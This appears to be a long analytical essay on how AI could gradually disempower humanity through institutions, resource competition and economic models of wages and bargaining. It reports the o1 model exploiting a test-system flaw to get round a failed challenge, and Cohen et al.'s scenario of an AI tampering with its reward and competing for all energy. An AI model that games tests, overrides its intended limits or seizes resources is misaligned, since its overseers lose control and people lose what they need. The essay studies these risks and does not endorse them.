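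Such countries have a mixed record. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both were desperately poor when their autocrats took power in the 1970s. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, report that deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. That supports the second of Drago and Laine's reasons, but the threat of revolt would offer people little protection if machines can detect and put down a revolt.

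Norway is more encouraging. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Today's democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before the money from machines arrived. But oil replaced only part of what Norwegians paid in tax, and they still staff the ministries, courts and army, so even Norway doesn't show that a democracy can last when the government needs none of its citizens' work.

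### How one loss leads to another

One institution might make up for the failure of another. If people lost their wages, for example, the government could tax the machine companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI revenue, but they warn that this can move the problem elsewhere. The citizens of the imaginary country, whose taxes used to fund the government, would now depend on it for their income. They would be fed, but the government would gain leverage over them.

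The same could happen with culture. Suppose machine-written propaganda spreads and citizens ask the government to regulate it. The government, which already pays their income, would then also decide what they may read about it. Citizens could instead demand a more direct say in government, such as frequent referendums, but that would give more power to whoever shapes public opinion.

Companies could spend money on politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and they can succeed in influencing a government even when the result is bad for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to spread to others, because whoever gains influence in one area has a reason to use it elsewhere. People can also use influence this way, as when a popular movement wins an election and breaks up a monopoly. The argument therefore shows only that institutions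 might fail to correct each other.

### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the legal right to decide. Effective control also requires that people can understand a decision well enough to judge it, refuse it without unbearable consequences, and reverse it later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar standard, the practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It counts only a permanent loss of this ability as disempowerment, so temporarily delegating a task would not qualify.

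People already defer to machines in serious matters. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon, which wrongly showed that money was missing. The courts had full authority to acquit them. But English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants couldn't get the records they needed to challenge it. Horizon was ordinary software, and the Post Office's managers defended it long after they had reason to doubt it, so we can't infer from this case how often people will defer to AI. Journalists, accountants, lawyers and the victims themselves eventually exposed the errors, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once in 2024. If machines had been doing most of these people's jobs, fewer people would have been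 in a position to notice the errors.

People can also lose the ability to reverse a decision if they don't use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which officials treat human judgment as slow and expensive and hand more decisions to machines. People then lose the skill to make those decisions and eventually to contest them. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop training for a job as soon as they expect machines to take it. A town could cancel its contract for the waterworks machine in the first year, while the old engineers still lived nearby. After 20 years, it might have nobody who could run the pumps, though it would still have the right to cancel.

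People don't need to understand everything, however. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. The town's residents don't need to check each valve if they can test the water themselves and have another supplier to turn to. The paper also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes between domination, in which machines exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which machines undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which machines play the key role in determining humanity's future. Residents with clean water and a spare supplier would have escaped domination and incapacitation, but they might still be disenfranchised.

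### Owners, voters and their advisers

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues ask how people would lose power they legally hold. Shareholders elect a company's board and voters elect a parliament, and neither group wants to be powerless. If a company's obedient machines spent its profits on something no shareholder wanted, the shareholders could tell them to stop. On this view, AI might concentrate power in a few people, but humans as a whole wouldn't lose it.

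David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered with examples from English history in an interview with Wiblin. The aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth it brought. Kings had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These examples show that legal ownership and rank don't guarantee lasting power. But the power went to manufacturers and ministers, who were human, so the examples support the critics' prediction at least as well as Duvenaud's.

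The difference may not matter much to most people, since either way they would depend on the goodwill of whoever held power. Mohseni shows that being useful doesn't give a group leverage if others can supply the same thing, because the buyer can make the suppliers compete. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the machines need and can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips, and few citizens control anything like that.

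Obedient machines could also help people keep power. A council member who couldn't follow the budget could ask her own machine to explain it, and to warn her if a proposal would leave the council with less say in ten years. If every machine does what its user asks, she should get an honest answer. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with other machines.

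Good advice would restore much of people's ability to understand decisions, but it might not enable them to refuse. Suppose two companies start at the same size. The directors of one tell their machines to make it grow as fast as possible, while the directors of the other insist that people approve every major decision. If approval cuts the second company's growth from 10 to 9 percent a year, it will be 83 percent as large as the first after 20 years. If approval cuts growth to 5 percent, it will be only 39 percent as large, and its directors may have to give up the rule or lose the company. Even if they foresaw this, they might be unable to prevent it alone. The outcome depends largely on how much growth companies lose by keeping people in charge, and on whether rivals can agree to share that loss. Machines could help them negotiate, but nobody yet knows how large the loss will be.

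### Resistance and the pace of change

People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in accounts like Kulveit's, society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He says these accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before it arrives.

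This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mostly to explain why it could fail. In the imaginary country, a strike would cost the government 40 units early on but only 2.5 later. Jedlička's early conflict would come while people still had a lot to withhold, which would improve their chances but not guarantee that they win.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what the machines can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet. Kulveit and colleagues would reject that comparison because AI, unlike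 electricity, could do the work of a judge or a tax inspector.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, people will have more time to notice a loss of influence and respond. But the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require rapid change, and a slow loss could be harder to notice. The officials and professionals who slow AI down are also often the ones who can still question a decision. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability that needs serious reform. Reformers would have to work out which slow steps waste time and which let someone reject a decision.

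Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the problem through indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gave up much of AI's output to keep its people in charge could fall behind one that didn't.

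## Which resources humans and machines both need

A company can leave a town short of electricity without any ill will, and a machine with its own goals could do the same. How much people would lose depends on which resources they and the machines both need, how plentiful those resources are, and how much the machines would take before stopping.

### Needs compared

| Resource | What people need it for | What machines need it for | Rival? |
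|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food, heating, transport, electricity | Computing, moving, manufacturing | Yes |
| Land | Farms, homes | Solar panels, data centers, mines | Yes, where both want the same site |
| Fresh water | Drinking, farming | Cooling, making chips | Yes, within one river basin or aquifer |
| Metals | Buildings, vehicles, wiring | Chips, panels, robots, wiring | Yes, though recycling recovers some |
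| Chips | Phones, cars, hospital equipment | Everything they do | Yes |
| Food | Staying alive | Nothing | No, but farmland and energy are |
| Breathable air | Staying alive | Almost nothing | No, but machines could spoil it |

Energy is the one need that neither humans nor machines can replace with something else. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive. The world's data centers used an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025, as much as the bodies of 550 million people. But people need their energy as food, while machines can run on electricity. A typical crop turns about 1 percent or less of the sunlight it receives into food, while a solar panel turns about 20 percent into electricity. A field covered in solar panels therefore supplies machines with far more usable energy than the same field planted with crops would supply to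 people.

Some of the other needs are easier to avoid. A person can't cut back much on drinking, but a data center can save water by cooling with air or recirculating its water, though this usually takes more money or electricity. Machines need chips, but people managed without them until the middle of the twentieth century. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, describes a shortage of one kind of memory chip used for AI and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

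People and machines may compete for a resource they both need, but both also have a reason to protect the supply. A factory owner who lives downwind of his own chimney, for example, has a reason to fit a filter. Machines won't compete for a resource that only people need, but they may not protect it either. They don't breathe, and oxygen corrodes their metal parts, so a machine that gave no weight to human welfare would have little reason to keep the air fit for people.

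### How much overlap drives one side out

*The Limits to AIs*, written by the chemist Ugo Bardi with the AI model Claude, describes a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, into one flask with one food supply. One species died out. The finding that two species can't coexist indefinitely on the same limiting resource became known in ecology as the competitive exclusion principle.

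A limiting resource is the one whose shortage stops a population from growing. Mice and people both need oxygen but don't compete for it, because they run short of other things first. Gause found a pair of *Paramecium* species that could live together because one fed mostly at the bottom of the tube and the other higher up.

The principle seems to protect people as long as machines' needs differ from theirs in some way, but partial overlap can be enough to drive one side out. In the standard model of two competing populations, the number of people a region can support is

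people = K − a × M

where K is the number it could support without machines, M is the number of machines it ends up with, and a is the number of people that each machine displaces. Suppose a valley can feed 10,000 people, and each data center with its solar panels takes farmland that would have fed 50. Twenty data centers leave room for 9,000 people, and 200 leave room for none. If each displaced only 25 people, it would take 400 to empty the valley.

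The outcome depends on what stops the machines from multiplying. If they run out of some metal after 20 data centers, humans and machines can coexist, but if farmland is the only limit, people lose all of it. Orangutans and palm oil companies need almost none of the same things except land, and the orangutans still lost their forests.

The model assumes that both populations grow until something runs out and that conditions stay the same. In real ecosystems, competitors often coexist. Dozens of kinds of plankton share a few nutrients in the same lake, partly because conditions keep changing before any one kind can displace the others. Data centers also don't reproduce as organisms do, and at present people decide how many to build.

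Bardi expects humans and AI to coexist. He compares the future border between them to the treeline on a mountain, above which grass survives because no trees grow there to shade it. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people live. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people.

One weakness of the comparison is that solar panels still work under clouds, though less well, whereas trees can't live above the treeline. Germany has installed more than 100 gigawatts of panels even though it is not a sunny country. Machines that had filled the deserts and still wanted more energy would have a reason to move on to the next best land. Bardi concedes that they could, but assumes they would find something better in space. He still expects them to mine whatever minerals people have left in the ground, so that humans might have to live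 by recycling the ruins of their civilization, in smaller numbers and with simpler technology.

### The argument from space

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose labs developed a type of neural network that Google later used for speech recognition, made the best-known version of the argument that most AIs would be more interested in space than in humans. He wrote in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017) that space is "hostile to humans but friendly to appropriately designed robots". Space also has far more resources, since the thin layer of Earth where life exists receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

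His figure is right, since Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. Sunlight in space also never stops and is stronger, at 1,360 watts per square meter by Bardi's figures, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Matter is plentiful too. The planetary scientist Phil Metzger, quoted in Discover's *Made in Space*, says the solar system could support a billion times as much industry as Earth has now.

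Earth alone has a lot of unused energy. According to Discover's *Our Next Billion Years*, the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that the sunlight falling on less than 0.5 percent of the Sahara would meet the world's energy needs. Panels that capture a fifth of that sunlight would need less than 2.5 percent of the desert.

But machines would start on Earth, where the mines, factories and power lines already are. By Bardi's figures, a panel in space receives about seven times as much light as a good one on the ground, so it is worth launching only if it costs less than about seven times as much as a ground panel to build, launch and maintain. He thinks the effective advantage is closer to ten or fifteen times. Until costs fall that far, a machine trying to save money would cover the deserts with panels first. Expanding into space would give machines no reason to abandon sites on Earth that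 were still profitable.

Growth is a further problem, because even a vast supply can only postpone a shortage if demand never stops growing. Data centers' electricity use is on course to double between 2025 and 2030. If it kept doubling every five years, then in a little over a century it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Moving into space would multiply the supply by 2.2 billion, but demand would reach that new limit after 31 more doublings, or about 155 years. These figures illustrate the effect of constant growth and are not a forecast.

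Schmidhuber doesn't promise in his essay that machines would leave Earth alone. He expects self-replicating robot factories to "transform the solar system" on their way to the rest of the galaxy. He thinks life will continue to fascinate some AIs, but perhaps only until they understand how it works. This doesn't trouble him, because he sees human civilization as one step toward greater complexity and not the last. Readers who want people to survive may find his argument less comforting.

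### Sparing a little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes the argument that machines would leave Earth alone because space has plenty of resources. He imagines machines surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Leaving a gap so that light still reached Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that machines would not spare Earth the sunlight just because they had plenty, as Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

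Yudkowsky argues that being rich enough to afford a gift is not a reason to give it. He isn't accusing Arnault of being mean. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", but Yudkowsky says that whether he would depends almost entirely on his wanting to. A machine that gave people no weight would close the gap for even the smallest gain.

This refutes the claim that the size of space makes alignment unnecessary. It doesn't show that size makes no difference, because the cheaper it is to spare Earth, the less a machine has to care about people in order to do it. Mohseni's formula for alignment lets us put a number on this. Suppose the machine's output and human welfare each run from 0 to 1, and human welfare falls from 1 to 0 if Earth goes dark. The machine will leave the gap if

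α × 1 > (1 − α) × 0.00000000045

so an α of one in a billion is enough.

If the machine hasn't yet left Earth and people need a tenth of the energy within its reach, sparing them means giving up that tenth, and α has to be above 0.09. That is about 200 million times as much alignment as the machine around the Sun needs. People would therefore be in most danger at the beginning, when sparing them would take a large share of the machine's energy. A machine that would have spared them once it had the whole Sun's energy might never face that choice, because it would already have taken their farmland.

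A machine might also want the Sun for its mass. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which could be used to make computers. If machines took the Sun apart, they would have to leave most of that material unused to preserve Earth's natural sunlight. They could light Earth artificially instead, but again only if they wanted to.

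The fascination Schmidhuber expects of AIs may not give them a motive to keep people. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, replies to his related hope that an AI which loved simple explanations would be good to have around. It suggests asking how such an AI, if it cared about nothing human, could get as many simple explanations as possible with the fewest resources. People are complicated and take a lot of resources to keep, so they are unlikely to be the answer.

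### When a machine would have enough

All these arguments depend on whether the machine's goal is satiable. Suppose a town has 1,000 units of energy, and compare three machines:

| Machine | Units it takes if people have no weight | Units it takes if each unit left to people counts for 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterworks that needs 50 units and gains nothing from more | 50 | 50 |
| Guard whose chance of failure is 1 percent divided by the units it uses | 1,000 | 10 |
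| Calculator that gains 0.001 from every unit | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The waterworks leaves 950 units for the town even though its goal gives no weight to people. The guard can never do better than a zero chance of failure, but it takes everything if nothing else counts, because more energy always brings it a little closer to zero. Each extra unit helps it less than the one before, so a very small weight on people is enough to stop it at 10 units. The same weight has no effect on the calculator, which gains as much from the last unit as from the first.

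Michael Cohen, then a researcher at Oxford, described a machine like the guard in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), written with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The advanced machine in the paper learns from rewards that people send when they are satisfied, and may conclude that it should pursue the reward itself. In an article for The Conversation, the three explained the danger with the example of a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The machine reads the number through a camera. Once it has found that its reward depends on what the camera sees, it can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera.

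The cheating uses hardly any energy. But the machine's goal also requires the camera to keep registering a 1 forever, and more energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans" will damage it. Cohen and his colleagues conclude that people would then compete with the machine "for every joule of usable energy on Earth", including the energy they need to grow food.

In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, Cohen put it more broadly: "In a world with finite resources, there's unavoidable competition for these resources." This is too strong, because the town in the waterworks example has finite energy and plenty to spare. Cohen's conclusion also requires that the machine have the "insatiable appetite for more energy" he mentions a moment later, and that it then be able to defeat people.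 According to the same report, the paper describes almost all its assumptions as "contestable or conceivably avoidable".

Designers could try to build machines that don't seek ever more resources. Cohen and colleagues discuss machines that look only a short way ahead, and quantilizers, which pick at random from the better actions instead of searching for the best one. Both might stop well before using all the available energy, though Cohen and colleagues have concerns about both approaches.

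Yudkowsky doubts that easygoing machines would last. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks training machines on harder problems makes them more tenacious. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model by asking it to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. The target computer failed to start, but the model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the target and had it print out the text.

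That is good evidence of persistence, but not of an insatiable goal. The o1 model needed only one piece of text, and a machine can work very hard for something limited and then stop. Yudkowsky's remark about the woods is a stronger argument, because the people who pay for AI always have a use for more of it.

He also argues that training could leave a machine with a jumble of a hundred goals. If more energy always served even one of them, the machine would have a reason to enclose the Sun. The other 99 would not protect people unless one of them gave the machine a reason to leave something for them. A machine with a goal that can be fully satisfied might also build a successor whose goal cannot be. The waterworks would gain nothing by building such a successor, but if it gave people no weight, it would have no reason to take care to avoid it.

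### Data centers today

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That was about 1.7 percent of the world's total, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. In April the agency projected that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 percent of demand. By November its projection under governments' stated policies was roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

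These shares are small, and most of the growth in the world's electricity use still comes from other uses. Data centers added about 70 terawatt-hours in 2025, while total use rose by more than 800. But each data center draws its power in a single place. According to slides by the IEA (2025), a large data center at that time used as much electricity as 100,000 households, the largest under construction would use as much as 2 million, and the largest announced would use as much as 5 million.

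More efficient technology hasn't reduced AI's total electricity use, because people's demand for what the machines produce has so far grown faster than efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Far more people used AI, and some newer uses, such as generating video or running agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

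A new data center can raise or lower household electricity bills. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year to run and supplies a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds half a billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If the grid has spare capacity, the same costs are spread over more electricity and the price falls to about 6.7 cents. If the grid needs new lines and power stations that cost another $80 million a year, the price rises to 12 cents, and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $200 more. If the data center's owner pays for the expansion, the household saves about $330 instead. The example leaves out fuel, but the IEA also finds that data centers don't necessarily raise prices, and that policymakers decide who bears the cost.

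Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that American voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, 2026. They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and in Wilmington, Ohio, they refused to rezone four sites for industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Some of the 40 results were advisory.

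Voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. These limits closely match the table of needs. 500,000 gallons would supply about 1,700 American homes, which typically use about 300 gallons a day each.

Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local grids, but notes that data centers can bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue. Betz (2026) reports concerns about energy bills and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, and Mahoney (2026) reports concerns about pollution in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. The votes show that many people already see data centers as rivals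 for things they need, though they don't measure how much harm data centers do.

The competition, however, is between people, not between people and machines. Companies want to build in Ohio and use the water because their customers will pay for what the machines produce, and some of those customers probably voted for the limits. This is an ordinary political dispute. A town can tax the owner, charge it for new power lines or refuse it a permit, and the owner can sue, offer better terms or try the next county.

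## Whether trade and property would keep humans provided for

Voters in Ohio can keep a data center away from their water by refusing it a permit. Some economists think people would need such protection less than they fear, because machines would gain from trading with people even if the machines did every job better. People with nothing to sell might instead live on what they own.

### Why a better producer still trades

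Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 designs or cook 50 meals, while a person can make 1 design or cook 2 meals. The machine is faster at both, but its owner gives up 2 designs for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a design for each meal she cooks.

If the owner wants meals as well as designs, he and the cook can trade. If they trade 1 design for 1 meal, the owner gives up 1 design instead of the 2 he would forgo by having the machine make the meal, and the cook gets a design for half an hour's work instead of an hour's. Both are better off at any rate between 0.5 and 2 designs per meal. Economists say that the cook has a comparative advantage in meals, meaning that she forgoes fewer designs to make a meal than the owner would by using the machine.

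If people can't cook enough meals to meet demand, some machines will have to cook too, and the price of a meal will settle at 2 designs. The cook then earns 4 designs an hour, which is four times what she could design by herself but only 4 percent of what the machine produces in that time.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) used this idea in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than humans at everything. His reason is that AI needs computing power, which is limited, and people don't. In his example, an AI doctor would create $1,000 of value by using some computing power for an appointment, and a human doctor would create $200. But the same computing power would create $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it makes sense to give the AI the engineering and the human the appointment, even though the AI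 is the better doctor.

Readers objected that computing would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it, so using it for a doctor's appointment would always mean giving up something else. That may be true, but *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how much people earn, how many jobs there are or who gets the gains. For example, the cook has a comparative advantage whether she earns 4 designs an hour or 1.

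### When food and machines need the same land

Smith's argument that trade protects people depends on something limiting the number of machines but not the number of people, and energy limits both. He acknowledged that if more energy were enough to produce more computing power, the most profitable course might be to let people starve and use the energy they would have consumed to run more AI.

Suppose the cook earns 32 designs for an eight-hour day and rents the plot that grows her food. Solar panels on that plot could power another machine for an hour a day, which would yield 100 designs. The machine's owner can offer the landlord up to 100 designs a day, and the cook can't offer more than 32, so she loses the plot. She still has a comparative advantage in meals, but she can't earn enough to rent the land that grows her food.

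The result changes if chips are scarce. If the chips for that extra hour cost 80 designs, the owner can offer at most 20 for the land, and the cook keeps it. Smith thinks the real world resembles this case. He cites Rock's Law, according to which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so something other than energy must be making computing power expensive. But this evidence comes from how people make chips now, and capable machines might find a cheaper way.

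Solar panels yield far more usable energy than crops, so the land that feeds one person could supply machines with about 2,000 watts, enough for one or two of today's most powerful AI chips. A comment under *AGI will not make labor worthless* concludes that if AI can do the same work with fewer physical resources than a person needs to stay alive, people will have a comparative advantage "only in theory".

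Moravec's robot-run companies would outbid people for necessities in this way, without stealing anything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* describes something similar that has already happened between humans on the Colorado River, where agricultural companies use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

Working horses fell out of use for a related reason. Their comparative advantage was in pulling things, and their feed was getting cheaper, but the city land used for stables and the time their keepers spent on them had become worth more in other uses. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them.

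Unlike horses, people can vote and own land. Smith expects most governments to limit AI's energy use, or tax its owners, before people starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he wrote that the real danger was that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy", and that readers could take his argument as a case for some limit on data centers. He therefore relies on politics as well as trade to protect people from that danger.

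### What full automation does to wages

Even if people can still afford land, their wages depend on how much work only they can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh modeled an economy in which production combines many tasks, from simple to complex. People can do all of them, and machines can do those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits how much the others add to output.

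The figures below follow from their formula and starting values, if the amount of machinery and other capital stays constant.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| 61% (starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 82% | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 2.80 | 0.50 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines produce more and people are still scarce in the tasks that remain. By the time machines can do 82 percent of tasks, the remaining 18 percent no longer provide enough work for everyone, so some people have to compete with machines for tasks that machines can do. By then, the wage is 64 percent below its starting level, although output has risen by 31 percent.

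More capital can reverse the fall in wages by making people scarce again. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, capital keeps pace, and wages rise forever. In two others, machines become able to do every task, within 20 years in one and five in the other. Wages collapse before that point in both, after about three years in the five-year case. In a fourth, a burst of automation is followed by slower progress. Wages collapse, then start growing again after about nine years, because some tasks are still too hard for machines.

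These simulations leave out land and minerals. Korinek and Suh then add an input in fixed supply that receives a tenth of all income. Even in the simulation with slow, steady automation, wages then peak after about ten years. With the same starting values, they eventually settle at 0.14, well below the lowest wage in the table.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a result that seems more cheerful. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which doesn't have to. In his model, machines eventually take over all the bottlenecks, though people may still work alongside them. A person's wage then can't exceed the value of the computing power that would replace her. A machine would need 4 percent of an hour to make the cook's two meals, so she earns the value of 4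 percent of a machine-hour, which is 4 designs, the same as before.

Smith expects the cost of diverting AI from its best uses to keep rising as society gets richer. In Restrepo's model, that cost levels off, and so do wages, while the economy keeps growing, so workers' share of income approaches zero.

Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before machines could do human work. If they weren't, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's has no computing power before the change. The closest match in the table is the top row, where machines do nothing and the wage is 0.50, the same as under full automation. Workers today earn more than that because they already have machines to work with, so full automation could lower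 their wages.

Restrepo adds that his proof fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The cook couldn't open her AI-free kitchen if she couldn't afford the land. He also argues that combined income from work and land would still rise, but the rise would help only people who own land.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why people might prefer to trade among themselves. In its model, money that a person spends on machines' products returns to her only if the machines buy from her. Suppose she gets 1 unit of value for each dollar she spends on her own products and 1.5 for each dollar she spends on a machine's, and that the machine spends all its money on hers. If she buys everything from the machine, she holds half the money in the long run and gets 0.75 units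 of value for each dollar in the economy. If she buys nothing from it, she ends up with all the money and gets 1. Buying from the machine is worthwhile only if its products are at least twice as good as her own. But the model is weak evidence that people would refuse to trade with machines, because it fixes prices and each side's spending pattern in advance, whereas real prices would adjust if one side kept accumulating money.

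Wages could also collapse before machines were better at every task. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people remain more skilled, but large AI firms coordinate so well that they undercut all the human employers. Wages then fall to whatever people could get outside those jobs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Matthew Barnett's estimates of a 33 percent chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 67 percent chance within a century. None of the models above can confirm those dates, because their results depend on an assumed pace of automation.

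### A peaceful bargain that leaves people poorer

In Mohseni's model, humans and machines are two parties that divide a fixed stock of resources, with no employers or wages. Mohseni asks what would make machines that don't care about people leave them enough.

One reason machines might provide for humans is that they depend on them. Let θ be the machines' independence, the fraction of their output they would keep if people stopped supplying work, institutions and equipment, so that their dependence is 1 − θ. Machines that give no weight to human welfare will never hand over more than a share 1 − θ of the resources in exchange for cooperation, because if they gave up more, they would do better alone.

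The share of resources people need depends on how productive those resources are in human hands. As in the example of the town, human welfare from a share x is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is that productivity. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands (s = 5), people need a share of 0.2 to be as well off as before. Exchange can secure that share only if 1 − θ is more than 0.2, so θ must be below 0.8.

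Suppose the machines can produce half of their maximum output without people (θ = 0.5). If they give people 0.2 of the resources in return for full cooperation, they can produce 80 percent of the maximum, so both sides gain. If θ is 0.9, the machines would lose by making the same deal, since they could produce 90 percent alone. They would offer at most 0.1 of the resources, which gives people a welfare of 0.39. Making the machines ten times as capable changes neither result, because it multiplies their output by ten with or without people.

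Comparative advantage shows only that people add something, which means that θ is below 1. Mohseni's stricter condition requires that what people add be worth more than the resources they need.

People may have further leverage if they can damage the machines when talks fail. Suppose θ is 0.9 and people could destroy 15 percent of the machines' maximum output. The machines would then give up to 0.25 of the resources to avoid a fight, though they would do better if people weren't there. If the machines become ten times as capable and people can still do only the same amount of damage, they could destroy just 1.5 percent of the machines' maximum output. People could then secure at most 0.115 of the resources, which is too little.

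Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. In the earlier case where θ is 0.5, if people's disagreement point (what they are left with if talks fail) is 0.32, as in the town, machines with almost all the bargaining power need to offer only slightly more than 0.32. That takes about 0.076 of the resources, provided people can still do their work on so little. People accept the offer and nobody fights, but human welfare is half what it was before AI.

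Rival machines could improve the offer by bidding against each other for human cooperation, up to a share of 1 − θ, or 0.5 in this case. But copies of one model, or machines run by one company, might bargain as a single party. If θ reaches 1, people have nothing to sell, so competition between machines wouldn't help them.

Mohseni also ran the model on 16,384 combinations of parameter values. Without alignment, a deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62 percent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37 percent. The machines' bargaining power explains the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not estimates of how likely such a deal is in reality.

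### How much the machines would have to care

If the machines don't need people and people can't damage them, people gain nothing from trading with them. In that case, people are as well off as they were before AI only if the machines give enough weight to human welfare.

Suppose the machines also have full bargaining power. They will hand over resources as long as they value the gain to people more than the loss to their own goal. Let κ be the machines' capability, measured as the output they get from one unit of resources. When people have just the share they need, another unit would raise their welfare at a rate of s/e, or about 0.37 × s. The machines will give them more than that share only if

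α × 0.37 × s > (1 − α) × κ

which means that α has to be above κ / (κ + 0.37 × s).

| Machine capability (κ) | Productivity in human hands (s) | Share people need | Weight the machines must give people (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

More capable machines give up more of their own output with each unit they leave to people, so they have to care more about people. Better bargaining would help people only a little. Mohseni finds that, when s is 5, the required weight under any way of bargaining is at least 0.76 at capability 10 and 0.97 at capability 100.

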